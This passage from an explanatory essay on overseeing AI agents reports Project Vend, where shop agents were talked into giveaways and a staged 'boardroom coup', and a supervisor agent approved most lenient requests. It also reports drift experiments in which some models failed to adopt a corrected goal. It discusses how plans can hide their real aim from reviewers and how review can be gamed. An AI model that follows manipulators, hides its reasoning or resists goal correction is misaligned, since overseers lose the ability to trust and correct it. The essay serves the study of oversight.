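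Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) studied the problem in a real office. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, had a Claude agent named Claudius run a small shop for Anthropic's staff. In the first phase, Claudius worked alone and lost money, partly because customers talked it into discounts and free items. In the second, the developers gave it newer models, better tools and a supervisor, another Claude agent called Seymour Cash. As chief executive, Seymour Cash set sales targets and received reports, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions.

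The shop's results improved, and weekly losses became rare. After Seymour arrived as chief executive, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, both of which meant losing all the revenue from a sale. Seymour refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many.

Anthropic suspects that the shop may have made money despite its chief executive, Seymour, but nobody can isolate Seymour's effect because the models and tools changed in the same period. The developers found it more useful to make Claudius follow a procedure. Claudius had to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic.

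Seymour kept its original goal. It demanded discipline and a 50% profit margin in its messages, but it didn't apply these standards to the requests it received. Anthropic attributes many of the problems to the models' training to be helpful, which led them to treat customers as a friend would. Seymour and Claudius used the same underlying model, so the supervisor had much the same weakness as the agent it supervised. Both also approved a contract to buy onions at a price fixed months in advance, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. At times the two agents spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", so regular contact with a supervisor did not even keep them focused on the shop.

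The setup was also open to manipulation. According to a Wall Street Journal account that To Vima republished, reporters who tested the shop persuaded Claudius to give away nearly all its stock within days and staged a "boardroom coup" against Seymour.

Andon Labs has nevertheless kept the basic structure in its later businesses, which include a café and a San Francisco shop. Each has a lead agent that acts as chief executive and sub-agents that handle purchasing, customers and logistics (Fortune, 2026). Dividing the work this way may be useful even if the lead agent is a poor reviewer. In Project Vend, an agent for custom merchandise helped more than the chief executive agent did, and Anthropic attributes this partly to the merchandise agent's clearly separate role.

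### Reviewing plans before the agent acts

Some researchers see periodic review as a way to align AI agents, or make them pursue the goals people intend. Seth Herd's *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment* proposes checking each plan before the agent carries it out. The harness asks a fresh instance of a language model, which took no part in the planning, how likely the plan is to achieve the stated goals, including safety goals as well as the task.

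The review can also cover the plan's side effects. One instance looks for the worst ones, others estimate the chance of each, and the harness averages their estimates. If the possible harm is too severe or too likely, the harness has the agent revise the plan or refers the decision to a person.

Herd argues that a harmful plan would have to get past a system of separate instances. The review should also take little extra work to adopt, because developers already have a reason to check whether plans will work, and the same procedure can check whether they are safe. *System 2 Alignment* makes a similar prediction about review and deliberation in general. The approach relies on goals that reviewers can read. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that language agents have such goals because they store them in ordinary language, and that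 this makes their behavior more predictable.

Herd's argument is theoretical, with no experiment, and dates from when GPT-4 and AutoGPT were the leading examples. Herd doesn't think internal review alone is reliable enough for an agent to run unsupervised.

**The reviewer may share the planner's faults.** A fresh instance of the same model has the same training, and a misleading sentence in the plan can sway it too. Seymour's approvals show how this can happen even when the reviewer has clear standards. Herd suggests using several kinds of model, asking about the plan from different angles and giving reviewers outside tools. Changing the model may help only a little, because different models often make the same mistakes.

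The drift experiments provide a better argument for a fresh reviewer. If an agent drifted because it was copying its own earlier actions, a fresh instance that has never seen those actions can't copy them. Fresh instances should therefore help with faults an agent picks up during a run, but much less with faults from its training.

An essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog proposes using many largely independent safeguards, rather than one kind of check, so that developers can notice a misaligned model and correct course. Examples are audits of a model's internal workings, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring after release. These safeguards use different evidence, so they are less likely to miss the same problem than several reviewers reading one plan.

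**A stated plan may leave out the real aim.** A reviewer who reads only the plan can then approve a step without knowing its purpose. Herd discusses two ways written reasoning can mislead. Models might learn to hide extra meaning in ordinary text. They also don't always rely on the reasoning they write, since altering the written steps sometimes leaves the final answer unchanged.

Herd replies that an agent that gets no further reinforcement learning is under no direct pressure to deceive its reviewer, and that giving models smaller pieces of a problem leaves less room for hidden reasoning. The first argument is weaker now that researchers increasingly train agents with reinforcement learning on long tasks, as Shen and colleagues describe. If the training rewards plans for passing review, it may favour plans that only look safe. Herd also concedes that developers will be tempted to loosen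 a review that rejects too many plans.

*Giving AIs safe motivations* discusses a related approach called open agency, which builds a more transparent agent from opaque models. People can inspect what the models pass to each other, though not everything that happens inside them. Reviewers can also compare what an agent says with its effects. In the trading simulation, the unsold stocks revealed a problem even when the agent stated the right goal. This comparison works only after the agent's aim has affected something the reviewer can observe, which is too late if the action is irreversible.

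Better correction makes a bad goal more dangerous, because checks that help an agent finish useful tasks also help it finish harmful ones.

In an emergency-room test, Menon and colleagues told agents to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step. An agent that moved the sickest patients to the front received a higher drift score. A perfect outer loop would have put the insured patients first again. Menon and colleagues also warn that agents that strongly resist drift may be less willing to accept correction. At present, a deceptive agent may fail because it can't keep its goal for long enough.

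Herd accepts that an agent may pursue its goals faithfully and still interpret them differently from the people who set them. Herd therefore keeps external review in the proposal and treats corrigibility as the most important goal to give the agent. Someone outside the loop must check the results and be able to change the goal.

The agent must then act on the change. Menon and colleagues tested this by rewriting the instructions after the agent had pursued profit for 15 quarters. The GPT and Gemini models switched to cutting emissions immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, although the reasoning version of Claude usually succeeded. Since the old history seems to keep some models from switching, a harness that changes an agent's goal should probably also restart it in a fresh context, with the new goal and an accurate record of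 the current state.
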